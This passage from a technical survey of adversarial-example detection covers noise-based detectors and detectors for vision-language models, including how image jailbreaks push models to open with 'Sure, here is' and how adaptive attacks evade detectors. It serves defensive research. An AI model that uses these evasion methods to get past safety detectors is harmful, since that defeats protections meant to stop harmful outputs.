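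The step count covers a known weakness in the noise check. An attacker can pass the noise check by pushing an image deep into the wrong class, but the image is then so far from the decision boundary that it fails the step count. Tramèr and colleagues report that an earlier defence relied on a similar noise check alone, and that other researchers broke it in 2018.

Tramèr and colleagues found that the detector fails because many adversarial inputs are both stable under noise and close enough to the boundary to pass its two checks. They started with an adversarial image that the model misclassified with very high confidence and moved it back towards the original until it passed both. This attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and to less than 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the images.

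In the original evaluation, one version of PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time and another more than 32%. Their success rates normally differ by a few percentage points at most, so the gap suggested that something was wrong. Tramèr and colleagues traced it to the code, which left out the step that makes PGD change every pixel by the same amount. Without that step, the size of each change depends on the size of the gradient. For one of the two versions, the gradient can be 100,000 times smaller when the network is confident than when it is unsure, so the attack barely changes images that the network classifies confidently.

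The detector used the same code to count steps, so a high count could mean that the gradient was small, even if the boundary was close. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with standard PGD, but they don't say how much better. Their result is conclusive for the published version, but a corrected version might be harder to evade.

### Attackers who cannot see inside the model

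If a company keeps its network private and lets users see only the answers, an attacker can still train a stand-in network on those answers. Mahmood and colleagues tested this kind of attack and found that the noise test helped much more on CIFAR-10 than on Fashion-MNIST. The table shows how the CIFAR-10 result depends on how much of the training data the attacker has. An attack fails if the system labels the image correctly or flags it.

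| Attacker's share of the training data | Attacks that fail, no defence | Attacks that fail, noise test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | 89.7% |
| 25% | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 61.1% |
| 75% | 39.2% | 58.8% |
| 100% | 25.9% | 57.8% |

The test helped at every level. Its largest gain, 31.9 points, was against the attacker with the most data, who still succeeded 42% of the time.

But the version that Mahmood and colleagues built also lowered accuracy on clean images, from 92.8% to 71.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.6% to 75.5% on Fashion-MNIST. Roth and colleagues' own version had lost only 0.2 points on the wide ResNet. The two groups set the thresholds differently, so Mahmood and colleagues may have tested a much stricter detector than the original.

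A strict detector stops some attacks just by flagging many images. If the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from false alarms, the test flagged about 23% of the clean images that the network had classified correctly. Flagging 23% of all inputs at random would have stopped 23% of the successful attacks, a gain of about 17 points against the strongest attacker. By this rough estimate, only about half of the 31.9-point gain came from telling attacks and clean images apart. On Fashion-MNIST, the same calculation gives a 17-point gain from random flagging, but the test gained 2.4 points against the strongest attacker, so it may have flagged attacks less often than clean images. The estimate is rough partly because the attackers trained different stand-ins for the defended and undefended systems, and so submitted different images.

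These attackers also ran ordinary attacks on the stand-in, without trying to evade the test by keeping the log-odds in the normal range. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best attacks through a stand-in typically succeed less than half the time, so they are a poor way to disprove a claim of moderate robustness. The 57.8% in the table is therefore better read as an upper estimate of the test's protection when the network is private.

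### Detectors trained against strong attacks

The retraining experiment failed with a detector that reads twenty numbers. A detector that reads the whole image has more information, and the defender can train it from the start on attacks designed to fool it.

Yin and colleagues proposed a defence of this kind in 2020, with one detector for each class. Each detector learns to accept clean images of its own class and reject images of other classes, including those an attacker has altered. In one version, an ordinary classifier assigns the label, and the defence accepts the image only if the detector for that class does. In the other, the detector with the highest score determines the label. The original tests were careful enough that Tramèr and colleagues initially expected the defence to withstand their attack.

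The defence held up only in part. At a budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, a later attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 30% to 11% for the first version and from 55% to 37% for the second. The original attack on the first version was inefficient because it raised the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, when only the detector for the predicted class mattered. The second version's 37% is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves, but longer and repeated attacks reduced it by only one more point. Training against strong attacks therefore seems to have given this defence some real protection, unlike the noise tests.

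More recent results are much better. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) trained detectors that take images as input on attacks that Bryniarski and colleagues had designed to fool a classifier and a detector together. These attacks keep progress on fooling one network from undoing progress on fooling the other. Lapid and colleagues first trained each detector on ordinary PGD images, which it learned to detect perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. They then tested it against one of the stronger attacks, trained it further on that attack, and tested it again. The table gives averages over six detectors at a budget of 16/255. An attack succeeds if it fools both the classifier and the detector when the detector's false positive rate is 5%.

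| Data | AUC before | AUC after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 84% | 1% |
| SVHN | 0.00 | 0.99 | 98% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 0.00 | 0.99 | 98% | 0% |

An AUC of 0.00 means that practically every attacked image got a less suspicious score than every clean one. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same effect when the detection rate fell below the false positive rate. The further training reversed it almost completely. The detectors also did well against a second strong attack that they had not been trained on, and against attacks on classifiers other than the one used in training.

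These figures may overstate how well the method works, because the attack budget was twice the usual one for CIFAR-10 and larger changes are easier to detect. When Lapid and colleagues reduced the budget, as an attacker is free to do, the attack succeeded up to 17% of the time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though it still never succeeded on SVHN. A system that rejects 5% of clean images is also less useful than one that accepts them all. Lapid and colleagues say that their method involves no trade-off with clean accuracy, but this is true only of the classifier, which stays the same.

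It is also unclear why the attacks failed. After the further training, the attacker's error stopped falling within a few steps and stayed far higher than before. Lapid and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that the gradient had stopped pointing in a useful direction, as in the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018. The second strong attack can't show which explanation is right, because it uses gradients too. An attack that doesn't need gradients would be a better test, as would an attempt by outsiders to break the defence, like the one that cut the accuracy of the earlier detectors from 55% to 37%.

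Even if the results are correct, they don't support the noise test, since these detectors add no noise and don't use log-odds. They suggest that a detector does better when it can use the whole image and learn which features to use.

### Noise tests on hardened classifiers

The noise test could also be applied to a classifier trained on adversarial inputs. It is hard to alter an image slightly so that such a classifier gives it the logits of an image from another class, so Tramèr and colleagues expect that their attack would probably fail against this combination. They leave open how well the noise test would do and whether a better attack exists. Roth and colleagues reported the accuracy of adversarially trained networks but did not run their test on them.

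*Beyond False Stability* reports a discouraging result on CLIP, where adversarial training largely removed the difference that noise tests rely on. The attacker also needs only a wrong label and an ordinary response to noise, not an exact copy of another image's logits, and the hardened wide ResNet still got 44.8% of PGD images wrong.

### Attackers who do not know about the test

The most modest reply is to use noise tests only against attackers who don't expect them. The detection rates do hold for standard attacks, and a company might reasonably want to catch people who download a well-known attack and run it unchanged. If the test misses an attack, the system is no worse off than it would be without the test, as long as nobody treats the test as a replacement for other safeguards.

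Even an attacker who doesn't know about the test may use an attack that evades it. Someone who wants an altered image to still fool the model after compression or printing has a good reason to average over random disturbances when making it. In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, averaging over noise was enough to reduce the detection rate to 3.6% at one noise strength. Testing at several strengths would help, since the same kind of attack was easier to detect at the others, but each one adds computation and increases the risk of false alarms.

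## Attack directions and image-text agreement in vision-language models

Most of the detectors described so far protect classifiers, where the worst an attacker can cause is a wrong label. A vision-language model writes free text about a picture, so an attacker has more possible targets, but a defender also has more interpretations of the picture to compare.

A vision-language model that answers questions about pictures has three parts. A vision encoder, often the one from CLIP, turns the picture into a series of feature lists. An adapter converts these into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model processes the converted picture and the user's question as one input, and each of its layers computes a new list of numbers for every position in that input. These lists are also features, but language-model researchers call them hidden states. The hidden state at the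 last position determines how likely each possible first word of the answer is.

A change in the pixels therefore passes through the encoder and the adapter into the hidden states, and from there into the answer. An attacker can pick any text, y₁ to y_m, and search for an image that makes the model likely to write it. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via a Single Vector*, write this goal as

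$$I_{adv} = \arg\min_{I'} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(y_i \mid I'),$$

where the image I′ must stay within the perturbation budget. PGD works well for this search because pixel values can change in tiny steps. Words can't, which makes it harder to search for an altered text.

*VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) separates misleading attacks from jailbreaks. A misleading attack produces a harmless but wrong answer, such as "a red fire hydrant" for a photograph of a dog with a frisbee. A jailbreak gets the model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Like other answers, a refusal depends on which words the hidden states make likely, so an image that makes "Sure, here is" the most likely opening can cause the model to give harmful instructions instead of refusing.

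### A single attacking direction

Huang and colleagues designed NEARSIDE, a detector based on a characteristic direction in the hidden states. The idea comes from work on steering language models, in which researchers averaged the difference between hidden states for two opposite behaviours, such as truthful and untruthful answers, and then added the resulting vector to change the model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues reasoned that an attack also switches the model from one behaviour to another, so there should be a vector for that switch.

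To find it, they take n pairs of inputs, each with an adversarial and a clean version, and record the last layer's hidden state at the last position, E. The attacking direction is the average difference:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(E^{i}_{adv} - E^{i}_{clean}\right).$$

The score of a new input is the length of its hidden state along this direction, E · D/‖D‖. NEARSIDE flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold t, which lies halfway between the average scores of the adversarial and clean training inputs:

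$$t = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(E^{i}_{adv} + E^{i}_{clean}\right)\cdot\frac{D}{\|D\|}.$$

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with an average of (2, 1) for clean inputs and (5, 5) for adversarial ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the score is 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second. The clean average scores 2 and the adversarial average scores 7, so the threshold is the midpoint, 4.5. An input with the state (4, 4) scores 5.6 and is flagged as adversarial, while one with (4, 2) scores 4.0 and passes.

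Huang and colleagues built a data set called RADAR, for training and testing, from photographs of everyday scenes. They altered the photographs with 5,000 steps of PGD at a budget of 32/255, four times the usual budget for CIFAR-10, to make two open models, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, produce harmful text. They kept a pair of clean and altered photographs only if two other models both classified the answer to the clean one as harmless and the answer to the altered one as harmful. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 each have one training set and three test sets of 500 pairs.

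The next table gives the detection rate for each test set, with the false positive rate in brackets. Huang and colleagues report accuracy instead of false positive rates, but the false positive rates can be calculated from the accuracy and detection rate because each set contains equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs. The last column gives results for a direction taken from the other model.

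| Model and source of the harmful text | Own direction | Other model's direction |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, HH-RLHF (same source as training) | 78.2% (9.4%) | 77.6% (49.0%) |
| LLaVA, derogatory sentences | 88.4% (0.4%) | 96.8% (58.0%) |
| LLaVA, Harm-Data | 43.0% (1.0%) | 71.0% (21.6%) |
| MiniGPT-4, HH-RLHF (same source as training) | 99.6% (0.8%) | 66.2% (10.6%) |
| MiniGPT-4, derogatory sentences | 63.2% (1.0%) | 80.6% (19.8%) |
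| MiniGPT-4, Harm-Data | 100% (0%) | 99.4% (5.2%) |

With its own direction, NEARSIDE was far more accurate than JailGuard, an earlier method that compares the answers a model gives for altered copies of an image. JailGuard's accuracy on the same sets was between 46% and 58%, close to guessing. NEARSIDE was also about 40 times faster on LLaVA, at 0.14 seconds per input, because it needs only one forward pass and doesn't require the model to generate an answer.

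The detection rate ranged from 43% to 100% across test sets. Huang and colleagues attribute this variation to the threshold, which they had fitted to the training set. A lower threshold would have caught 87.6% of the LLaVA attacks from Harm-Data, with a false positive rate of about 7%, but they could choose that value only after seeing the test results. The hidden state depends on the question as well as the picture, so a defender may need a new threshold for each kind of question.

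Fainter attacks were harder to detect. On smaller sets of 100 images made for LLaVA with the derogatory sentences, the detection rate was 98% with no limit on the changes, 89% with a limit of 64/255 and 70% with a limit of 16/255. An attacker would presumably prefer fainter changes if the attack still worked.

RADAR also leaves the false positive rate in everyday use unknown, because all of its questions come from collections of harmful text. Its clean inputs are harmful requests that the model handled well, with no ordinary questions such as what breed a dog is. Because of how Huang and colleagues selected the pairs, the direction may partly measure whether the model is about to comply with a harmful request, rather than whether someone has altered the picture. It would still be useful against jailbreaks, but much less so against misleading attacks.

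### Borrowing a direction from another model

The last column of the table shows whether a defender could protect a model without first attacking it. Two models store their hidden states in different coordinates, so Huang and colleagues reduced each state to 2,048 numbers and used 5,000 clean inputs to fit a linear map from one model's states to the other's. They then applied this map to the attacking direction.

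They conclude that the direction transfers. The detection rates support this, but the false positive rates were high on LLaVA, where the transferred direction flagged between a fifth and more than half of the clean inputs. It worked better on MiniGPT-4 but still flagged at least 5% of them. The transfer needed the fitted map. Without it, accuracy was between 51% and 54% on LLaVA and well below chance on two of the three MiniGPT-4 sets.

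Huang and colleagues did not test NEARSIDE against an attacker who knows about the defence. The score is a weighted sum of the values in the last hidden state, so an attacker who knows the weights could add it to the loss that PGD minimises, as Carlini and Wagner did with the density detector in 2017. This attack would fail if every harmful answer required a high score. But the score is only one number computed from thousands of values, and an average difference between two groups doesn't show that every harmful answer must shift the hidden state in that direction.

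### Harmless and jailbreak images move the state the same way

NEARSIDE compares attacked images with clean ones, so it does not isolate how adding any image changes the hidden state. Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) measured this change in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, using five models at three layers each, 15 cases in all. They gave each model the same harmful request without an image, with a harmless image and with a jailbreak image. They then subtracted the hidden state for the request alone from the hidden state for each request with an image.

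Harmless and jailbreak images moved the hidden state in similar directions. The cosine similarity between the two average shifts was at least 0.75 in all 15 cases and reached 0.99. Yin and colleagues attribute most of the shift to the presence of an image, whatever it shows.

This shared shift also seems to weaken refusals. Yin and colleagues tested the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model on requests that it always refused without an image. With a jailbreak image, it refused only 15.9% of them. Subtracting the average direction of the harmless-image shift from the hidden state in the middle layer raised the refusal rate to 61.9%, while subtracting a random direction of the same length left it at 15.9%. The harmless-image direction outperformed a random one by a clear margin in 13 of the 15 cases. These figures come from searching the model's first words for typical refusal phrases, a measure that gave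 an average gain of 41 percentage points across the cases. When another language model judged the answers, it counted many evasive replies as refusals even before the subtraction, and the average gain was 8 points.

Since the two directions nearly coincide, Yin and colleagues argue that jailbreak images differ from harmless ones in the size of the shift. In 12 of the 15 cases, the hidden state's position along the shared direction separates the two groups better than its distance from that line. But position is still a weak signal, with an average AUC of 0.66, against 0.59 for distance. In two cases its AUC was below 0.5, so the harmless images tended to lie further along the direction.

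Classifiers trained on the whole hidden state did far better, with an average AUC of 0.988. Removing the shared direction from the state first changed the AUC by less than 0.01. Most of the usable information about the attack must therefore be outside the shared direction, and a detector that measured only the size of the shift would miss it.

The high cosines also don't rule out a direction like NEARSIDE's. If h₀ is the hidden state without an image, then

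$$E_{adv} - E_{clean} = (E_{adv} - h_0) - (E_{clean} - h_0),$$

so the attacking direction is what remains after the shared part of the two shifts has largely cancelled out. In that middle layer of LLaVA-1.5, the cosine is 0.95, an angle of about 18 degrees. Two shifts of equal length at that angle differ by about a third of their length. At a cosine of 0.75, the difference is 71%. A remainder of that size could easily be consistent enough to use.

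The results on transfer probably don't contradict each other. Only LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B have hidden states of the same length, so Yin and colleagues could exchange directions only between these two. The cosine between the models' directions was at most 0.04, and a direction taken from the other model restored almost no refusals, in tests with 20 requests for each pair of layers. Yin and colleagues copied the directions unchanged, while Huang and colleagues first fitted a map between the two models and found that transfer failed without it. Two separately trained models can represent the same thing in unrelated coordinates, so the near-zero cosine doesn't show that the direction means something different in each.

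The two studies also used very different images. RADAR consists of photographs with small changes to the pixels. The audit used four collections of jailbreaks, including FigStep, which writes the forbidden instruction as text inside the picture. Such a picture is visibly unusual, so a classifier that separates it from ordinary photographs may only be recognising a picture of text. High scores on these jailbreaks are therefore weak evidence of how well a detector would catch an adversarial input in the narrow sense. The audit also assumed an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence. Yin and colleagues note that someone who knew the direction could look for an image that barely moves the state along it, and they leave that test to future work.

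### Comparing altered copies of the picture

Consistency checks work without an attack direction. For example, VALD, the method of Kadvil and colleagues, compares an image with ten copies that it has cropped slightly, blurred, compressed or partly masked. It is meant to counter misleading attacks.

The vision encoder first computes the features z of the image x and of each copy T_k(x). VALD accepts the image as clean if the average similarity is high enough:

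$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{sim}\big(z(x),\, z(T_k(x))\big) \geq \tau.$$

Kadvil and colleagues set τ so that about 95% of clean images pass. The check relies on strong alterations disturbing attacked images more than clean ones, just as strong noise changes CLIP's features more for attacked images. If an image fails, the model describes the original and all ten copies, and VALD compares the descriptions. If the descriptions also disagree, a larger language model combines them into one, keeping what most of them mention and dropping what appears only once or twice.

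In tests with three attacks, the detection rate was at least 99% on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2 and between 91% and 99% on Qwen3-VL. The false positive rates were 4.0% on LLaVA-1.5, 4.6% on MiniGPT-v2 and 7.0% on Qwen3-VL. Most of the missed images on Qwen3-VL seem to have been failed attacks, because sending every image through the full procedure hardly improved the descriptions.

When 5% of the images were adversarial, only about 57% of the images VALD flagged were adversarial. These false alarms matter less for VALD than for a detector that rejects images, because a clean image flagged by mistake still gets a good description, although it takes 22.9 seconds instead of 1.9. One attack on LLaVA-1.5 reduced the similarity between the model's descriptions and those written by people from 0.72 to 0.27, and VALD restored it to 0.72.

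None of the attacks was designed to defeat VALD, but M-Attack was as effective against a version of VALD that used only crops as it was with no defence. M-Attack crops the image repeatedly while searching for an adversarial change, so that the change still works after cropping. The similarity to human descriptions was 0.36 in both cases, and rose to 0.67 with VALD's full mix of alterations. Kadvil and colleagues take this as a reason to use a mix, but an attacker who knows the mix can include all of it in the search, just as attackers averaged over noise to get past the noise tests.

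### Drawing the picture again from its caption

In MirrorCheck, which Fares and colleagues introduced in 2024, the vision-language model describes the image, an image generator draws a new picture from the description, and an encoder such as CLIP compares the new picture with the original. If an attack has made the model describe a dog as a fire hydrant, the generator draws a hydrant and the two pictures don't match.

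Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, compared their detector, FlowGuard, with MirrorCheck. The table gives the share of attempts that still produced a harmful answer from LLaVA-1.5-7B on one of their three sets of harmful requests.

| Attack | No defence | MirrorCheck | FlowGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the image, budget 16/255 | 51.0% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
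| APGD (a variant of PGD), budget 4/255 | 56.2% | 14.1% | 6.4% |
| FigStep, instruction written in the image | 84.0% | 17.2% | 7.2% |
| Altered image with altered text | 96.0% | 23.6% | 8.7% |
| Long text with many fake dialogues | 58.4% | 54.2% | 14.2% |

MirrorCheck stopped about three quarters of the successful attacks that altered pixels. It did almost nothing against the text attack, as expected, since an unaltered picture gets an accurate description. Jailbreaks are generally hard for it to detect, because an attacker who wants a harmful answer doesn't need the description to be wrong.

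MirrorCheck also performed badly on poor photographs. On VizWiz, which contains questions about photographs taken by blind people, the system's accuracy fell from 56.2% to 38.1% with MirrorCheck in place. If false alarms caused the whole loss, MirrorCheck flagged about a third of the pictures for which the model had answered correctly. Each check takes 4.5 seconds. These figures come from the designers of a competing method, who used the same settings throughout and tried no attack designed to fool MirrorCheck.

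### Text alone, image alone and both together

FlowGuard runs the model three times and records the probabilities of the first word of the answer. P_text comes from the user's question without the image, P_image from the image with a neutral request such as "Describe this image", and P_both from the question and image together. Four numbers summarise how the three sets of probabilities are related:

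$$U_v = \mathrm{KL}(P_{both} \,\|\, P_{text}), \qquad U_t = \mathrm{KL}(P_{both} \,\|\, P_{image}),$$

$$R = 1 - \mathrm{JSD}(P_{text} \,\|\, P_{image}), \qquad S = \frac{H(P_{text}) + H(P_{image})}{2} - H(P_{both}).$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is large when the second set of probabilities predicts the first poorly. U_v and U_t therefore measure how far the joint prediction departs from the prediction for the text or the image alone. JSD is a symmetric measure based on KL that ranges from 0 to 1, so R is high when text and image lead to similar predictions. H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and S is how much combining text and image reduces that uncertainty. If the separate predictions have entropies of 3 and 2 bits and the joint one has 1 bit, S is 1.5. If the joint prediction has 3 bits, S is −0.5, which means that combining them made the model less certain.

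Yeon and colleagues compute these numbers for 10,000 ordinary questions about pictures and train an isolation forest on them. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a point as an outlier if only a few splits separate it from the rest. FlowGuard needs no adversarial inputs for training. It can also run on a commercial model if the provider reveals the probabilities of the most likely words. On GPT-4.1-mini, where these probabilities are available, it reduced the average success rate of attacks to 10.4%.

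FlowGuard's false positive rate was 2.4%. The success rates in the table make it look slightly better than it is, because many attempts failed even without a defence. FlowGuard missed about 12% of the PGD attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and about 24% of the text attacks that would have.

Most attacks make the model less certain when it gets both text and image, and this is a more useful signal than agreement between the two. S alone had an AUC above 0.88 on every set of attacks. R alone had an AUC of about 0.32 on one set that split the harmful meaning between text and image, so on those attacks the separate text and image predictions agreed more than they do for clean inputs. A detector that used only the entropy of the joint prediction did badly, so the joint prediction has to be compared with the separate ones.

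Yeon and colleagues tested a defence-aware attack that adds a penalty, weighted by λ, for the distance between an input's four numbers and the average for clean inputs. FlowGuard flags inputs with an anomaly score above 0.5.

| Weight λ | Harmful answers | Average anomaly score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.5% | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 88.2% | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 42.1% | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 6.8% | 0.48 | 0.52 |

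The table doesn't quite establish Yeon and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker can get a harmful answer or a normal score, but not both. At λ = 1, 42% of attempts produced a harmful answer and the AUC had dropped to 0.78, so some of the scores probably overlapped with those of clean inputs. They don't report how many attempts achieved both. They also didn't test any weights between 1 and 10, where the average score crosses the threshold.

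The attack's task was also harder than necessary. It aimed for the average of clean inputs, although an input only has to fall within the normal range. It also kept λ fixed throughout the search, and neural fingerprinting had withstood that kind of attack until its designers let the weight adjust. Yeon and colleagues used a substitute goal because the isolation forest has no gradient, but attackers had beaten earlier detectors without usable gradients by approximating them.

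In another test, they altered the text and the image separately so that each pushed the model towards the opening "Sure, here is". This produced harmful answers in 86.4% of cases without a defence and 11.2% with FlowGuard. S fell from an average of 0.42 for clean inputs to −0.31, because the two alterations agreed on the first word but not on the probabilities of the others, which the attacker had not tried to match. The same person usually supplies both the text and the image, so the two aren't independent measurements like those from a camera and a LiDAR. A stronger attack could adjust both together, taking the four numbers into account.

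### Response profiles

The newest of these methods, from *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), protects classifiers like CLIP by measuring a picture's similarity to a fixed set of general descriptions unrelated to the class labels. An attacker has to change which label is closest to the picture, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far assume that the attack also disturbs the picture's similarities to these descriptions.

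They reduce the similarities to 43 numbers. Twenty-eight summarize the responses in seven categories of description, such as the average and highest in each. Others measure whether related descriptions get similar responses, how far the responses are from those of clean images, and how much the responses change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small neural network, trained on clean and adversarial images, turns the 43 numbers into a score.

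Across three image collections, three versions of CLIP and five attacks, the detector's AUC was 0.91 to 1.00 when it was trained and tested on the same attack. When it was trained only on PGD, its AUC on the other four attacks was 0.90 to 1.00. Its advantage over simpler methods depended on the data. On STL-10, with one version of CLIP, the response profile had an AUC of at least 0.97, while the classifier's highest class probability had an AUC of only 0.63 to 0.88. On Tiny-ImageNet, with the same version, the class probability did slightly better than the profile against four of the five attacks.

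Most of the extra information comes from the two numbers that measure stability under slight changes. For PGD on CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of 5%, the category numbers and two closely related ones detected 74% of attacks. Adding the two stability numbers raised this to 88%, and all 43 numbers together reached 93%. Like the noise tests, the profile is therefore vulnerable to an attacker who searches for an image that stays stable.

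Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested attacks adapted to the detector. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.82 for PGD, 0.79 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.77 for an attack that bends the image instead of changing its colours. On STL-10, it was between 0.81 and 0.86. Without this adaptation, the AUC was at least 0.98 for all three attacks on a similar model. Four older detectors, which measure distances or density in feature space, did worse under the same conditions, with average AUCs between 0.65 and 0.75. But at an AUC of 0.79, a threshold low enough to catch most attacks would also flag many clean images.

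## What robust detection would imply about robust classification

Researchers have had to break most detectors one at a time, with an attack designed for each. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, found a way to judge a detector's reported results without attacking it. It rests on a theorem that anyone with a detector robust to changes of size ε can use it to build a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2. The classifier would be far too slow to run, but a detection claim is doubtful if it implies an implausibly robust classifier. This is easier to judge than the detection claim alone because researchers have measured the robustness of classifiers much more thoroughly than that of detectors.

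### Building a classifier from a detector

The theorem treats a classifier and its detector as one system, which either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version of x within ε. Robust accuracy with detection is the share of clean images on which the system is robust. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error, so a system that rejects everything scores zero.

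Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2, to x̂. The new classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the system on x̂. If the system gives a label, the classifier returns it.
2. If the system rejects x̂, the classifier searches all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and returns that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, it guesses.

To see why this works, picture a large ball of radius ε around x and a small ball of radius ε/2 around x̂. The small ball contains x, because x̂ is at most ε/2 away from it. The system accepts x, so the search always has something to find. The small ball also lies entirely inside the large one, since any image x′ in it satisfies

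$$d(x, x') \leq d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \leq \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon.$$

The system correctly labels every image it accepts inside the large ball, so whatever the search finds has the right label. If the system is robust on 90% of images at distance ε, the new classifier is robust on at least 90% at ε/2, and its clean accuracy is at least as high as the system's.

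Error-correcting codes work in the same way. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. Two flipped digits can't turn one codeword into the other, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. The receiver can correct only one error, by choosing the nearest codeword, so 110 becomes 111. In Tramèr's analogy, clean images are the codewords and the attacker's change is the noise on the line.

### The converse and its cost

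A classifier robust at ε/2 also yields a detector robust at ε. This detector rejects an input if any image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. An attack that changes x to x̂, at most ε away, succeeds only if every image within ε/2 of x̂ gets the same wrong label, including the image halfway between x̂ and x. But the halfway image is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always right, so the attack fails.

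Tramèr states the converse for any measure of distance, but the proof requires an image halfway between the original and the perturbed one. Such an image exists for L2 and L∞ distances, but not always for L0, which counts whole pixels.

In the converse direction, the detector has lower clean accuracy than the classifier, because it also rejects clean images near a decision boundary. Its clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2, so a classifier with 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 would give a detector for 8/255 that rejects or mislabels 21% of clean images.

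Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, built a fast version that uses PGD to look for a nearby image with a different label. Their adversarially trained network had 44.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without rejection. They report 63.4% with rejection in one experiment and 45.8% in another, apparently for the same kind of model and attack, so the gain could be large or negligible.

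Robust accuracy with detection is also a lenient measure, because rejecting an altered image carries no penalty. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, describe an MNIST detector that rejected only 1.8% of clean images and had 75.5% robust accuracy with detection against changes of up to 0.4. For 99.3% of test images, a change of at most 0.02 could trigger a rejection. An attacker could use small changes like these to make a self-driving car repeatedly hand control back to its driver.

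For two classes, Chen and colleagues worked out what a stricter measure requires. Suppose that rejecting a change smaller than αε also counts as an error, and that the detector rejects inputs within δε of the decision boundary. Its error is then at most the classifier's robust error at distance

$$\epsilon' = \max\{(\alpha + \delta)\epsilon,\; (1 - \delta)\epsilon\}.$$

With α = 0 and δ = 1/2, this gives Tramèr's ε/2. If rejecting changes of up to a quarter of the budget counts as an error, the best choice is δ = 3/8, and the classifier must be robust at 5ε/8.

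### Checking a claim of 90%

Tramèr imagines two claims about CIFAR-10, one of a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 and one of a detector with 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. The classifier would have drawn immediate suspicion, because the best one known, trained without outside data, had about 79%. The detector sounds more believable, even though, by the theorem, it could be converted into a slower classifier with the same robust accuracy at 4/255.

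Classifiers have improved since then. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in *VanillaBench* has 75.28% accuracy under attack at 8/255 and 93.6% on clean images. Its accuracy at 4/255 must lie between these figures, and linear interpolation gives about 84%. The true value is probably a little higher, since the classifier in Tramèr's comparison lost accuracy more slowly at small budgets than at large ones. A network trained for 4/255 might do better. With one fast training method in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), accuracy was 42.4% at 8/255 and 62.1% at 4/255.

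By this rough estimate, a detector that reaches 90% at 8/255 would now imply a classifier about five points better than the best known, compared with eleven points in Tramèr's example. Such a claim would still need to be tested with a strong attack before anyone believed it, but it would no longer be far beyond known results.

The check is more informative for detectors tested at 16/255, because they imply a classifier at 8/255, where the record is known. Lapid and colleagues reported that attacks at 16/255 got past their retrained CIFAR-10 detectors 1% of the time, with 5% false positives. Even if the classifier mislabelled 10% of clean images, that would imply 84% robust accuracy at 8/255, almost nine points above the record. But their attack succeeded up to 17% of the time with a smaller budget, and an attack at 16/255 could make the same changes, so it could succeed at least as often.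 Using 17% instead of 1% lowers the implied accuracy to 78% minus the classifier's error on clean images, which is close to the record. The 1% figure therefore looks too good, while 17% is believable.

### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. Most of the papers give separate error rates, which Tramèr combined into a cautious lower limit:

$$\text{robust accuracy with detection} \geq 1 - (\text{false positives} + \text{missed attacks} + \text{clean errors}).$$

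Some images may count under more than one heading, so the actual claim can be higher. The table compares eight of the 14 with the best classifier Tramèr found at half the budget.

| Detector | Data and budget | Claim with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds noise test | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Noise check with a step count | ImageNet, L∞ 26/255 | 7% | 5% |
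| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Masking the most influential pixels | ImageNet, L∞ 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| Feature density and dropout | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| One detector per class | CIFAR-10, L2 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Evidence from all layers | CIFAR-10, L2 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Principal components | ImageNet, L∞ 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

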